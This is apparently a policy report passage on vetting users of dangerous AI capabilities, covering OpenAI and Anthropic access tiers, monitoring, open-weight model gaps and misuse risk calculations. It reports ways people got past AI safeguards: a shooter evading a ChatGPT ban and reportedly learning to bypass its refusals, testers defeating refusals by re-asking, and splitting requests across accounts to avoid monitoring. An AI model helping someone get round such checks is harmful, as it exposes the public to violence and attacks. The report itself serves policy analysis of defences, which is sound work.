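| China | No national rule, though large suppliers such as BGI follow an industry protocol | Voluntary |

None of these places yet requires every supplier to screen, so someone whom a careful supplier refuses can look for a careless one, much as the Odessa gunman found a seller who ran no checks. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers. Even that would prevent less than 80 percent of the danger if malicious buyers sought out the other suppliers. They also want disclosures to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, which is in tension with a public list of compliant suppliers.

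Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the screening requirement to private sales, and NTI wants Congress to combine them. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did leaders of American synthetic DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Large DNA companies have a commercial reason to support it, because a universal rule would impose the same costs on rivals that now skip the checks. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a rule could also favour large companies over small ones that find compliance harder to afford.

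The EESC (2026), an advisory committee of the European Union, would go further and license the people allowed to receive the riskiest products, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Suppliers would no longer each have to judge strangers by their email addresses, and a refused customer could not just try another company. A public office would decide which scientists to trust, though it would almost certainly have licensed the scientist at Fort Detrick.

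## How do AI companies vet users of dangerous capabilities?

AI companies give the public restricted versions of their strongest models and lift some restrictions for users they have vetted. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both check a customer's identity. For the riskiest work, they also ask about the customer's profession, purpose and security. Most of these programmes date from 2026, and neither company has published figures showing how much misuse the programmes prevent.

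The approach follows what the researcher Toby Shevlane called "structured access" in a 2022 paper. He argued that developers should let people use a powerful AI system without giving them a copy, so that the developer can limit what they do with it. A gun dealer loses control of a rifle when the buyer leaves the shop, but an AI company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how approved customers use it and revoke their access the same day. None of this applies to open-weight models, which people download and run themselves.

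### Checking who the customer is

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Organisations needed a government-issued ID to access its advanced models, and each ID could verify only one organisation, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The company now asks for an ID, business records or both, depending on the product. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that reviewers may check a business's details against official registers and screen it for compliance or other risks. Individuals photograph a physical ID and may have to take a selfie.

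Anthropic runs a similar check through a contractor, Persona Identities, when a customer wants certain capabilities or when its routine checks trigger one (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*).

These identity checks are closest to negative vetting, because a customer with valid documents passes unless the screening finds a problem. They make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and they give investigators a lead after an attack. But someone planning to shut down a hospital's computers would still pass with a valid passport, just as a future mass shooter with no record passes a gun check.

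### Cybersecurity

The skills that help people find and fix software flaws also help attackers exploit them. AI companies therefore make their public models refuse many security requests, but this also obstructs honest professionals such as penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to see whether a criminal could get in. Vetting lets the companies relax the refusals for these professionals.

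The table shows the main programmes as of December 2026. Each company decides who gets into its programme, except that Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier together with the US government.

| Programme | What the company asks about | What approval unlocks | Kind of vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Official ID, business records or both | Certain models and features | Mostly negative |
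| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Identity, account security and defensive purpose | Fewer refusals of defensive requests on some models | Light positive |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | The organisation, its security work and its purpose | Specialised cybersecurity models | Positive |
| OpenAI's biology programmes | The organisation, its research and its safety controls | Biology models, or fewer restrictions on general ones | Positive |
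| Anthropic Defense Access | Identity or business registration, type of work, account security | Defensive work such as analysing malware | Light positive |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | The same, plus proof of professional testing and staff background checks | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | Positive |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | The same, plus authority and need to test critical systems | The riskiest tests, such as those on power grids | Positive |

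OpenAI introduced Daybreak's two tiers in August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 percent. The test measured whether a model responded, not whether its answers would work in a real attack. Still, the results show that passing the lighter Blue check opened up very little of the most dangerous work, so the Red approval matters far more.

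OpenAI has since kept its newest models behind the stricter check. It relaxes the refusals of its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users, who need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. In reviewing applications, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last is clearly positive vetting, because a harmless applicant could still fail it.

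An individual applicant needs a paid account and must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a physical security key to log in, which makes it harder for a criminal to bypass these checks by taking over the account of someone who has already passed.

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, through a partnership called Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. It chose them largely for the importance of their software, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). They also had to meet its security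 requirements. This is strict positive vetting, and a company had little chance of passing unless millions of people depended on its software.

Anthropic loosened the restriction quickly. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with filters against hacking and sensitive biology. Less than three months earlier, only a handful of organisations could use such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model. Everyone can therefore use that model, and vetting determines whose requests go through the filters.

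Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers through which security workers have been able to apply for more advanced capabilities since October. Every tier includes Mythos. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access shows an ID, describes the work and accepts the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Eight months earlier, the same researcher could have used Mythos only by working for one of about 50 chosen organisations.

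For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and a sample of recent work. The one-year rule would delay someone who set up a front company, as Aum Shinrikyo did to buy chemicals, unless they had planned ahead. The other evidence mostly shows competence, which a malicious hacker may also have.

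### Biology

OpenAI offers biologists two kinds of access. It relaxes restrictions on its general models for approved organisations, and it provides GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for business customers in the United States in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved staff, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

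GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research includes the most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says the company monitors Discovery users more strictly. This makes sense if Research customers have already passed a more demanding review, but it means OpenAI watches users with access to the most capable models less closely.

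Anthropic introduced vetted access for biology later. In August 2026, its Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields had to use its less capable Opus models. Anthropic was then building an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By late November, researchers could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't cover biology, so the ordinary biology filters still apply to a vetted penetration tester.

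Both companies rely heavily on the customer's own institution, much as DNA suppliers rely on biosafety officers.

### Google's limited releases

Google has also restricted some specialised models. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organisations and professionals who applied to use it for research. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, lets academics request the parameters of AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial use. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Both schemes use positive vetting, since applicants have to show a suitable purpose.

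Companies can also have commercial reasons to limit a release. AlphaFold 3 is valuable to a sister company of Google that develops drugs. Google can't monitor or switch off a copy that a university has downloaded, so AlphaFold 3's restrictions offer much weaker protection than those on a model that stays on the company's servers.

### Who checks the person at the keyboard?

The stricter programmes mostly vet organisations, and the organisations then choose the users. Up to 75 people can use one company's Red Team Access, and up to 25 can use its Specialized Access. An administrator can add a colleague from the approved team without a new application. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies, but for everyone else it relies on the employer to attest that it runs background checks.

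OpenAI's biology programme works much the same way. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks the customer to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, limits on privileged staff, "background checks where appropriate" and a named person who watches for insider threats. A customer that suspects misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

Even when an AI company looks for evidence that an organisation is legitimate, the organisation's employees have often passed only an ordinary background check, which searches for criminal records. The scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed both checks.

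Relying on the employer is still reasonable, because managers see their staff every day and the contracts give the company a reason to watch for misuse. OpenAI's terms, for example, make most customers cover its legal costs if someone misuses their access. But a company that wants the model has little incentive to discover that one of its best testers is untrustworthy.

### Monitoring and losing access

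Approved users remain under some supervision. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and its cybersecurity programme requires that people be able to review what automated systems flag.

Some customers, however, have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data, and they can keep that arrangement for their own internal security work. They may have good reason to, because a record of everything a bank's testers asked could help an attacker break into the bank. Anthropic plans a system that would run the safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

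Either company can withdraw access quickly. Anthropic says it may narrow or end access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms let it suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety or for its business. An individual can also lose Daybreak access by removing the required security key from the account. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

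Withdrawing a customer's access helps only if the company notices the misuse in time. A customer who asks for a working attack on a water company may be noticed immediately, but one who splits the job into dozens of ordinary-looking questions may not. Misuse is hardest to detect among the users for whom vetting matters most, such as approved penetration testers, because their legitimate work involves asking how to break into computer systems.

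### A nationality test that nobody could run

In June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check which of its users were foreign nationals.

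To comply with the US government's order, Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. It shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone instead. The government hadn't published the order, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026)).

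On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It revoked the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to bring back the restrictions. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

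A ban on foreigners is a crude form of negative vetting, since it would have blocked a Norwegian hospital's security team but not an American criminal. The episode also gives AI companies a commercial reason to collect more identity documents, because a company that already knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving American customers.

### Checks by companies that rent out computing power

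Developers who train their own models don't need OpenAI's approval, but they do need a great deal of computing power, which many of them rent. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require computing providers to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. The checks would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so a student renting one chip for a weekend would be unaffected. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

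Egan and Heim saw this as more precise than export controls on chips. A government can't easily recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can limit how much computing power a customer rents or end the customer's access. But a customer might divide a large project among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. The proposal would also do little to stop someone from misusing an existing model, which takes far less computing power than training a new one.

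In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The department still had not made the rule final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that was the legal basis for the reporting requirement. An order from Trump's first term was still a legal basis for the identity checks.

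The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to foreigners' use of restricted chips over the internet. It would not set standards for vetting the users of a finished model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes are based mainly on their own contracts.

### What anyone knows about performance

The best public evidence on fake customers concerns the copying of AI models rather than attacks. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest customer could easily reach. Anthropic identified the campaigns partly from patterns across many accounts, which checking each customer separately would probably have missed.

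Well-funded groups could therefore get large numbers of accounts past the ordinary controls, but this isn't evidence that they could get Red Team Access. The accounts were not in a trusted access programme, and the copying happened before the current tiers existed. An organisation that needs thousands of accounts is also easier to detect than an attacker who needs one.

OpenAI has disclosed and corrected a technical problem in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. It also told some users to reapply under its current rules, which suggests that the faulty process had approved people without a proper check. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused them.

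In describing their programmes, neither company gives the number of applicants, the share refused, the number of users removed for misuse or any error rates. The FBI publishes its gun denials and successful appeals, but even with those figures, the effect of the checks on violence remains uncertain. Without similar figures for AI access, outsiders can't even work out how many people the checks stop.

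The benefits are better documented. By June 2026 the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google then fixed. These results are a good reason to give defenders access, but they don't show whether an attacker also passed the check and kept quiet.

### Privacy

TechRadar reported that some users worried about their data when Anthropic announced its ID checks in April 2026. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images and selfies, that nobody uses them to train Anthropic's models, and that it collects as little data as it can. Anthropic can still look at the records when it reviews an appeal, and it may have to hand them over if it receives a valid legal demand.

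ID images can still be stolen when a contractor stores them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a company handling its customer support might have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users. People can't replace their faces as easily as a stolen password. The case for collecting IDs is therefore strongest when companies require them only from people who want a dangerous capability, and much weaker when they require them from someone who wants help with an essay.

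### Shutting out honest users

Vetting also keeps out people who would use the capabilities well. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced cybersecurity tools. About 200 organisations were then in Glasswing or about to join. Anthropic expected many rival companies to have equally capable models within six to 12 months. If attackers get such models anyway, a hospital waiting for approval loses time it could have spent fixing its software.

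Identity documents can be an obstacle. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes being locked out because his Taiwanese ID was in Chinese and his account was in English. He later matched the account to his passport but couldn't try again. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, though it resembles the mistaken matches in gun checks. OpenAI says its staff can't override a verification result or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

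Biologists have a similar complaint. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial research. Its plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities, so a small laboratory in Kenya would have to apply as an institution with a business agreement.

The companies have answered some of these objections by widening access and by letting customers benefit without being vetted themselves. A hospital can hire an approved security firm to use the model on its behalf, and OpenAI gives access only to the firm. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. These measures help, although a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not be able to afford a security firm.

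### The power to choose

A company that controls the best tool for finding software flaws can decide which security firms prosper, and may have to judge applications from its own competitors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give them wide discretion over suspensions. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and banned users appeal, but its own staff review the appeals. An American who is refused a gun can challenge the decision under federal law, including in court.

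Companies can reply that they have to act quickly, that they will take much of the blame if a customer causes a disaster, and that businesses normally choose whom they serve. Those are good reasons to let a company suspend a suspicious account immediately, but less convincing ones for still denying an honest researcher an explanation or an independent appeal weeks later.

Letting the government decide wouldn't necessarily be fairer. In June, an unpublished order cut off foreign users without any finding that a particular person was dangerous. A public licensing body with written criteria could avoid both problems, much as the EESC's proposed licences would for buyers of risky DNA. But it would probably take longer than Anthropic's two-day target and would have to rewrite its criteria every few months as the models improved.

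## Would vetting AI users stop catastrophic misuse?

Vetting users would probably make a catastrophic attack with AI less likely, but vetting alone couldn't make one unlikely. A check that stops three attackers in ten is useful against fraud, because each fraud it prevents saves money. But if a single success could start a pandemic, the seven it misses are still an enormous danger. Vetting also works only while a model stays on a company's servers, and models that anyone can download are only months behind.

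### What carries over from guns

A person planning a first attack often has no record for a background check to find, whether he wants a gun or an AI model. Searching for convictions would probably help an AI company even less than it helps a gun dealer, because almost nobody has been convicted of making a biological weapon, and a burglary conviction is a poor predictor of who might try to make one.

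Verifying somebody's identity doesn't reveal their intentions either. Asking for an employer and a research record would exclude far more people, including most angry young men with no laboratory affiliation. It would still let in an authorised insider, such as the scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters.

Blocked AI users can also look elsewhere, often more easily than refused gun buyers. A refused gun buyer has to find someone else with a gun to sell, who may rob or report him. A blocked AI user can try another company, borrow a colleague's login, or download a model at home without meeting anyone.

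### What an AI company can do that a gun dealer can't

The table compares how much control the supplier keeps after the check.

| | Gun from a dealer | Model on a company's servers | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier see how the customer uses it? | No | Usually | No |
| Can the supplier allow some uses and block others? | No | Yes, imperfectly | Only through safeguards that the user can remove |
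| Can the supplier take it back? | No | Yes, the same day | No |

These differences matter because people's actions often reveal their intentions. A man buying a rifle for a massacre behaves at the counter much like a man buying one to hunt deer, but an AI user who wants help with a weapon usually has to describe at least part of the problem. The company can compare his requests with the purpose he gave when he applied. It can also unlock one capability and keep another blocked, whereas a gun dealer can't restrict what a buyer shoots at.

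Revoking a user's access protects better against misuse that requires the model's continued work than against misuse that requires only information. Someone who uses an AI agent to break into a network may need the model for hours or days, so closing the account could stop the attack. But someone who needed only one missing piece of advice can still use it after the account is closed.

### Tumbler Ridge

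A shooting in Canada shows how both kinds of control can fail around the same person. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Police believe she killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home before attacking the local secondary school. Officers had visited the home several times because of concerns about her mental health. Her firearms licence had expired in 2024, Unpublished.ca (2026) reported.

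Police had also removed guns from the home a couple of years earlier but returned them after a successful court petition, according to Global News (2026). Three days after the attack, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said officers had never previously seized the two guns they believed she had used. In October, an FBI complaint quoted messages in which she allegedly planned to use a rifle that police had confiscated and given back, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). Both accounts could be true if she changed her plan and used different guns.

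The FBI filed that complaint against an American accused of conspiring with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A US grand jury indicted the accused later that month, The Canadian Press reported, but an indictment isn't a conviction. The accused told officers that the shooter had stolen guns and ammunition from her family's gun safe, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). If that is true, the case resembles Sandy Hook, where the attacker also used guns from home.

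OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, more than seven months before the attack, over conversations that suggested possible violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24 (2026). The company said the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*.

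The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded her ChatGPT ban with a second account. OpenAI has systems to stop banned users from returning, but it found this account only after the RCMP named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI promised to get better at catching people who evade bans, strengthen its rules on contacting police, and set up a direct contact for Canadian officers, The Canadian Press reported. British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest into the weapons, mental health services and the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). In October, a federal panel was still reviewing whether to ban the type of rifle mentioned in the FBI complaint.

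None of this shows that AI caused the attack. In September, a journalist who had obtained some of her conversations reported that she had learned from ChatGPT how to get round its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). A media report in November alleged that ChatGPT had also given her advice about weapons (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). Even if both reports are right, she might have done the same without a chatbot. She also allegedly spoke daily with the accused American for six months before the attack (The Canadian Press, 2026, *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge*).

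An identity check on every account would have made it harder for her to return to ChatGPT, but it would not have kept her from another company's chatbot or from the guns. A police referral might have done more. In June 2025 the police knew about the household's guns and her mental health but not about the conversations that OpenAI had seen. OpenAI presumably didn't know about the guns. Those facts look more alarming together than separately. Still, the police had already visited repeatedly, and one more visit might have changed nothing. If OpenAI reported every violent conversation, officers would also have to sort through many people who were writing fiction or venting.

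### Ten attempts

An attack with a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than the Tumbler Ridge attack did. To see what vetting can do about such an attack, suppose that ten people try to cause a catastrophe with AI, and each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 percent. For *n* attempts that each have a chance *p* of succeeding, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

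If vetting removes three of the ten attempts, the risk falls to 30 percent, and if it removes nine, the risk is still 5 percent. If all ten attempts went ahead, each one's chance of success would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent to bring the risk down to 1 percent. Vetting alone would have to stop about 98 percent of attempts to reach that level.

A much weaker filter is good enough for card fraud. Suppose criminals attempt 100,000 frauds a year, at $500 each, and a check stops 30 percent of them. The bank saves $15 million a year, refunds the victims of the rest, and studies the successful frauds to improve the check. In the catastrophe example, vetting also reduces the expected number of successes by 30 percent. But a bank can absorb the remaining losses while it improves the check, whereas a country might not recover from one engineered pandemic.

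The risk also accumulates. If ten attempts happen every decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 92 percent without vetting and 83 percent with it.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In every row, the ten attempts have an average success rate of 5 percent before vetting.

| Assumption | Risk without vetting | Risk after vetting blocks three people |
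|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 5 percent each | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| All attempts succeed or fail together | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Even odds that the method can work at all, and 10 percent each if it can | 33 percent | 26 percent |
| The three blocked people switch to an open-weight model, with a 3 percent chance each | 40 percent | 36 percent |
| Two experts with 20 percent each, eight novices with 1.25 percent each, and vetting blocks three novices | 42 percent | 40 percent |
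| The same ten people, but vetting blocks both experts and one novice | 42 percent | 8 percent |

Attempts that use the same model may not be independent, because the model either can or can't get an amateur past the hardest step. In the extreme case, ten attempts all succeed or all fail, so removing three attackers doesn't change the chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker can also improve the odds for everyone who tries later by finding a way around the safeguards and posting it online.

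The last two rows show that the attackers' skill can matter more than their number. Vetting could stop most applicants with bad intentions and still barely reduce the risk, if the ones it stops would have failed anyway. A well-funded group like Aum Shinrikyo, with qualified staff and a registered company, is more likely than a lone teenager to pass, and probably more likely to succeed in carrying out an attack.

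Positive vetting could still stop far more than three in ten, as long as the people it excludes can't get the same help elsewhere. The danger that AI adds comes largely from people who couldn't do the harm without it. Most of them have no laboratory, no employer in the field and no publications, so vetting should be good at excluding them. It would do little about a trained virologist, but he may need little help from an AI model anyway.

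### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models make that last condition hard to meet, because people can download them without approval. Researchers therefore try to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best models that companies keep on their own servers.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's current score. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks both general ability and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on hacking tasks. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, eight of them with private test data.

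| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

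The gap in the 2026 figures is roughly three to seven months. It may be somewhat larger in practice, because developers can tune models to public tests and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap on hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. This report has no comparable figure for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

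Open-weight models can already do some dangerous work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, its predecessor, GLM-5.2, kept pace with a leading closed model for the first 11 of 32 steps but then stalled. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was well below the newest closed models on hacking.

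Built-in refusals are a weak barrier. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI (2026) adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

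This means vetting can reduce the risk only for a limited time. Suppose the ten attempts are spread evenly over five years, and an equally useful open-weight model appears after six months. Vetting that stops 30 percent of attackers until then reduces the risk only from 40 to 39 percent. Even perfect vetting during those six months would leave it at 37 percent.

The delay still helps if defenders use it. AISI calls it a preparation period for cyber defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. The same delay helps less in biology, because nobody can patch the human immune system, and stockpiling vaccines or improving ventilation takes years.

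Some dangerous capabilities could be kept from becoming downloadable. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, thinks this argument is overstated and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports their dispute and notes that the White House's voluntary reviews of powerful models reportedly don't cover open ones. Papadatos is right about the most dangerous biological capabilities, where defenders respond most slowly. But a rule against releasing them in one country would do little if developers in another kept publishing them.

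### Vetting and monitoring together

For models that stay on a company's servers, vetting and monitoring work better together. Monitoring can pick up signs of intent that an application form won't contain, and vetting reduces the number of people the company has to watch.

Suppose ten of a company's 10 million users are planning attacks, and its monitoring system flags 90 percent of them and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The system would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 harmless people. Now suppose the company blocks the dangerous capability for everyone except 10,000 vetted users, one of whom is an attacker. The same system would flag about ten harmless people and probably the attacker. Staff could examine every case in a day or two.

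Vetted users' honest work often resembles an attack, so the system might flag as many as 5 percent of them. Staff would then have about 500 people to look into, and could call their employers.

Verified identities also make it easier to connect suspicious requests. An attacker can split a job among several anonymous accounts so that no single account looks alarming. This is harder to do if each account needs a different person's passport. Requests sent to different companies would be harder to connect than requests sent to one, unless the companies shared information about the people they ban.

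Several imperfect barriers together can greatly reduce the risk in the ten-attempt example. Suppose vetting stops 30 percent of attempts, monitoring stops 80 percent of the rest, and DNA suppliers stop 72 percent of what remains, as in the invented example of synthetic DNA. Each attempt's chance of success falls from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent, and the overall risk falls to about 2 percent. Without vetting, the overall risk would be about 3 percent, so the other barriers account for most of the reduction in this calculation, although vetting may be part of what makes monitoring so effective.

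The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is optimistic. An attacker patient enough to build a convincing research career is probably also careful about what he types. Staff also have to decide how to respond to each warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

### How much to rely on vetting

Vetting can be worth its cost even if it is unreliable. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, reducing its chance from 40 to 30 percent saves 100,000 lives on average. Basic checks are also cheap. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites a commercial service that verifies identities from $2 each. Reviewing a laboratory's research and safety controls costs much more, but only a small share of users need access that requires such a review.

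*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that identity checks can give virologists the help they need while deterring people with bad intentions. It also points out that a banned user who wants to try again has to get past the check again. This matters because getting round an AI model's safeguards often takes many attempts, and free anonymous accounts make it easy to keep trying.

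Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends checking users' identity and trustworthiness, using banks' customer checks as a model, and deciding in advance which uses deserve access. It also recommends restricting who may retrain a model, since retraining can add dangerous skills without anyone reviewing them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require similar checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as Egan and Heim proposed.

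How strongly identity checks deter people depends on what they want. The sender of the anthrax letters tried to stay hidden, so having to verify his identity might have deterred him. It would presumably not have deterred the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who killed herself. People who expect to die in an attack have little reason to fear that police will identify them afterwards, although a verified name could still help police find them beforehand.

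Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 against relying on efforts to restrict powerful AI to a few people or organisations. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce and tend to concentrate power, and would rather strengthen real-world defences such as computer security and pandemic preparedness. Their argument is about restricting AI in general, so it doesn't show that a company should give strangers its most dangerous tools. But it applies with some force to vetting, because better ventilation or a faster vaccine helps against every attacker, including insiders, people with open-weight models and people who never used AI.

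Vetting could even increase the risk if it makes companies more willing to offer dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company would otherwise have withheld a model from everyone, and each of the ten attackers would then have had a 5 percent chance of success. Because the company trusts its checks, it releases the model to approved users. The checks stop three attackers, but the other seven now have an 8 percent chance each. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds rises from 40 to 44 percent. Vetting makes everyone safer if the company would otherwise have released the model to the public, but it may not if the company would have withheld it.
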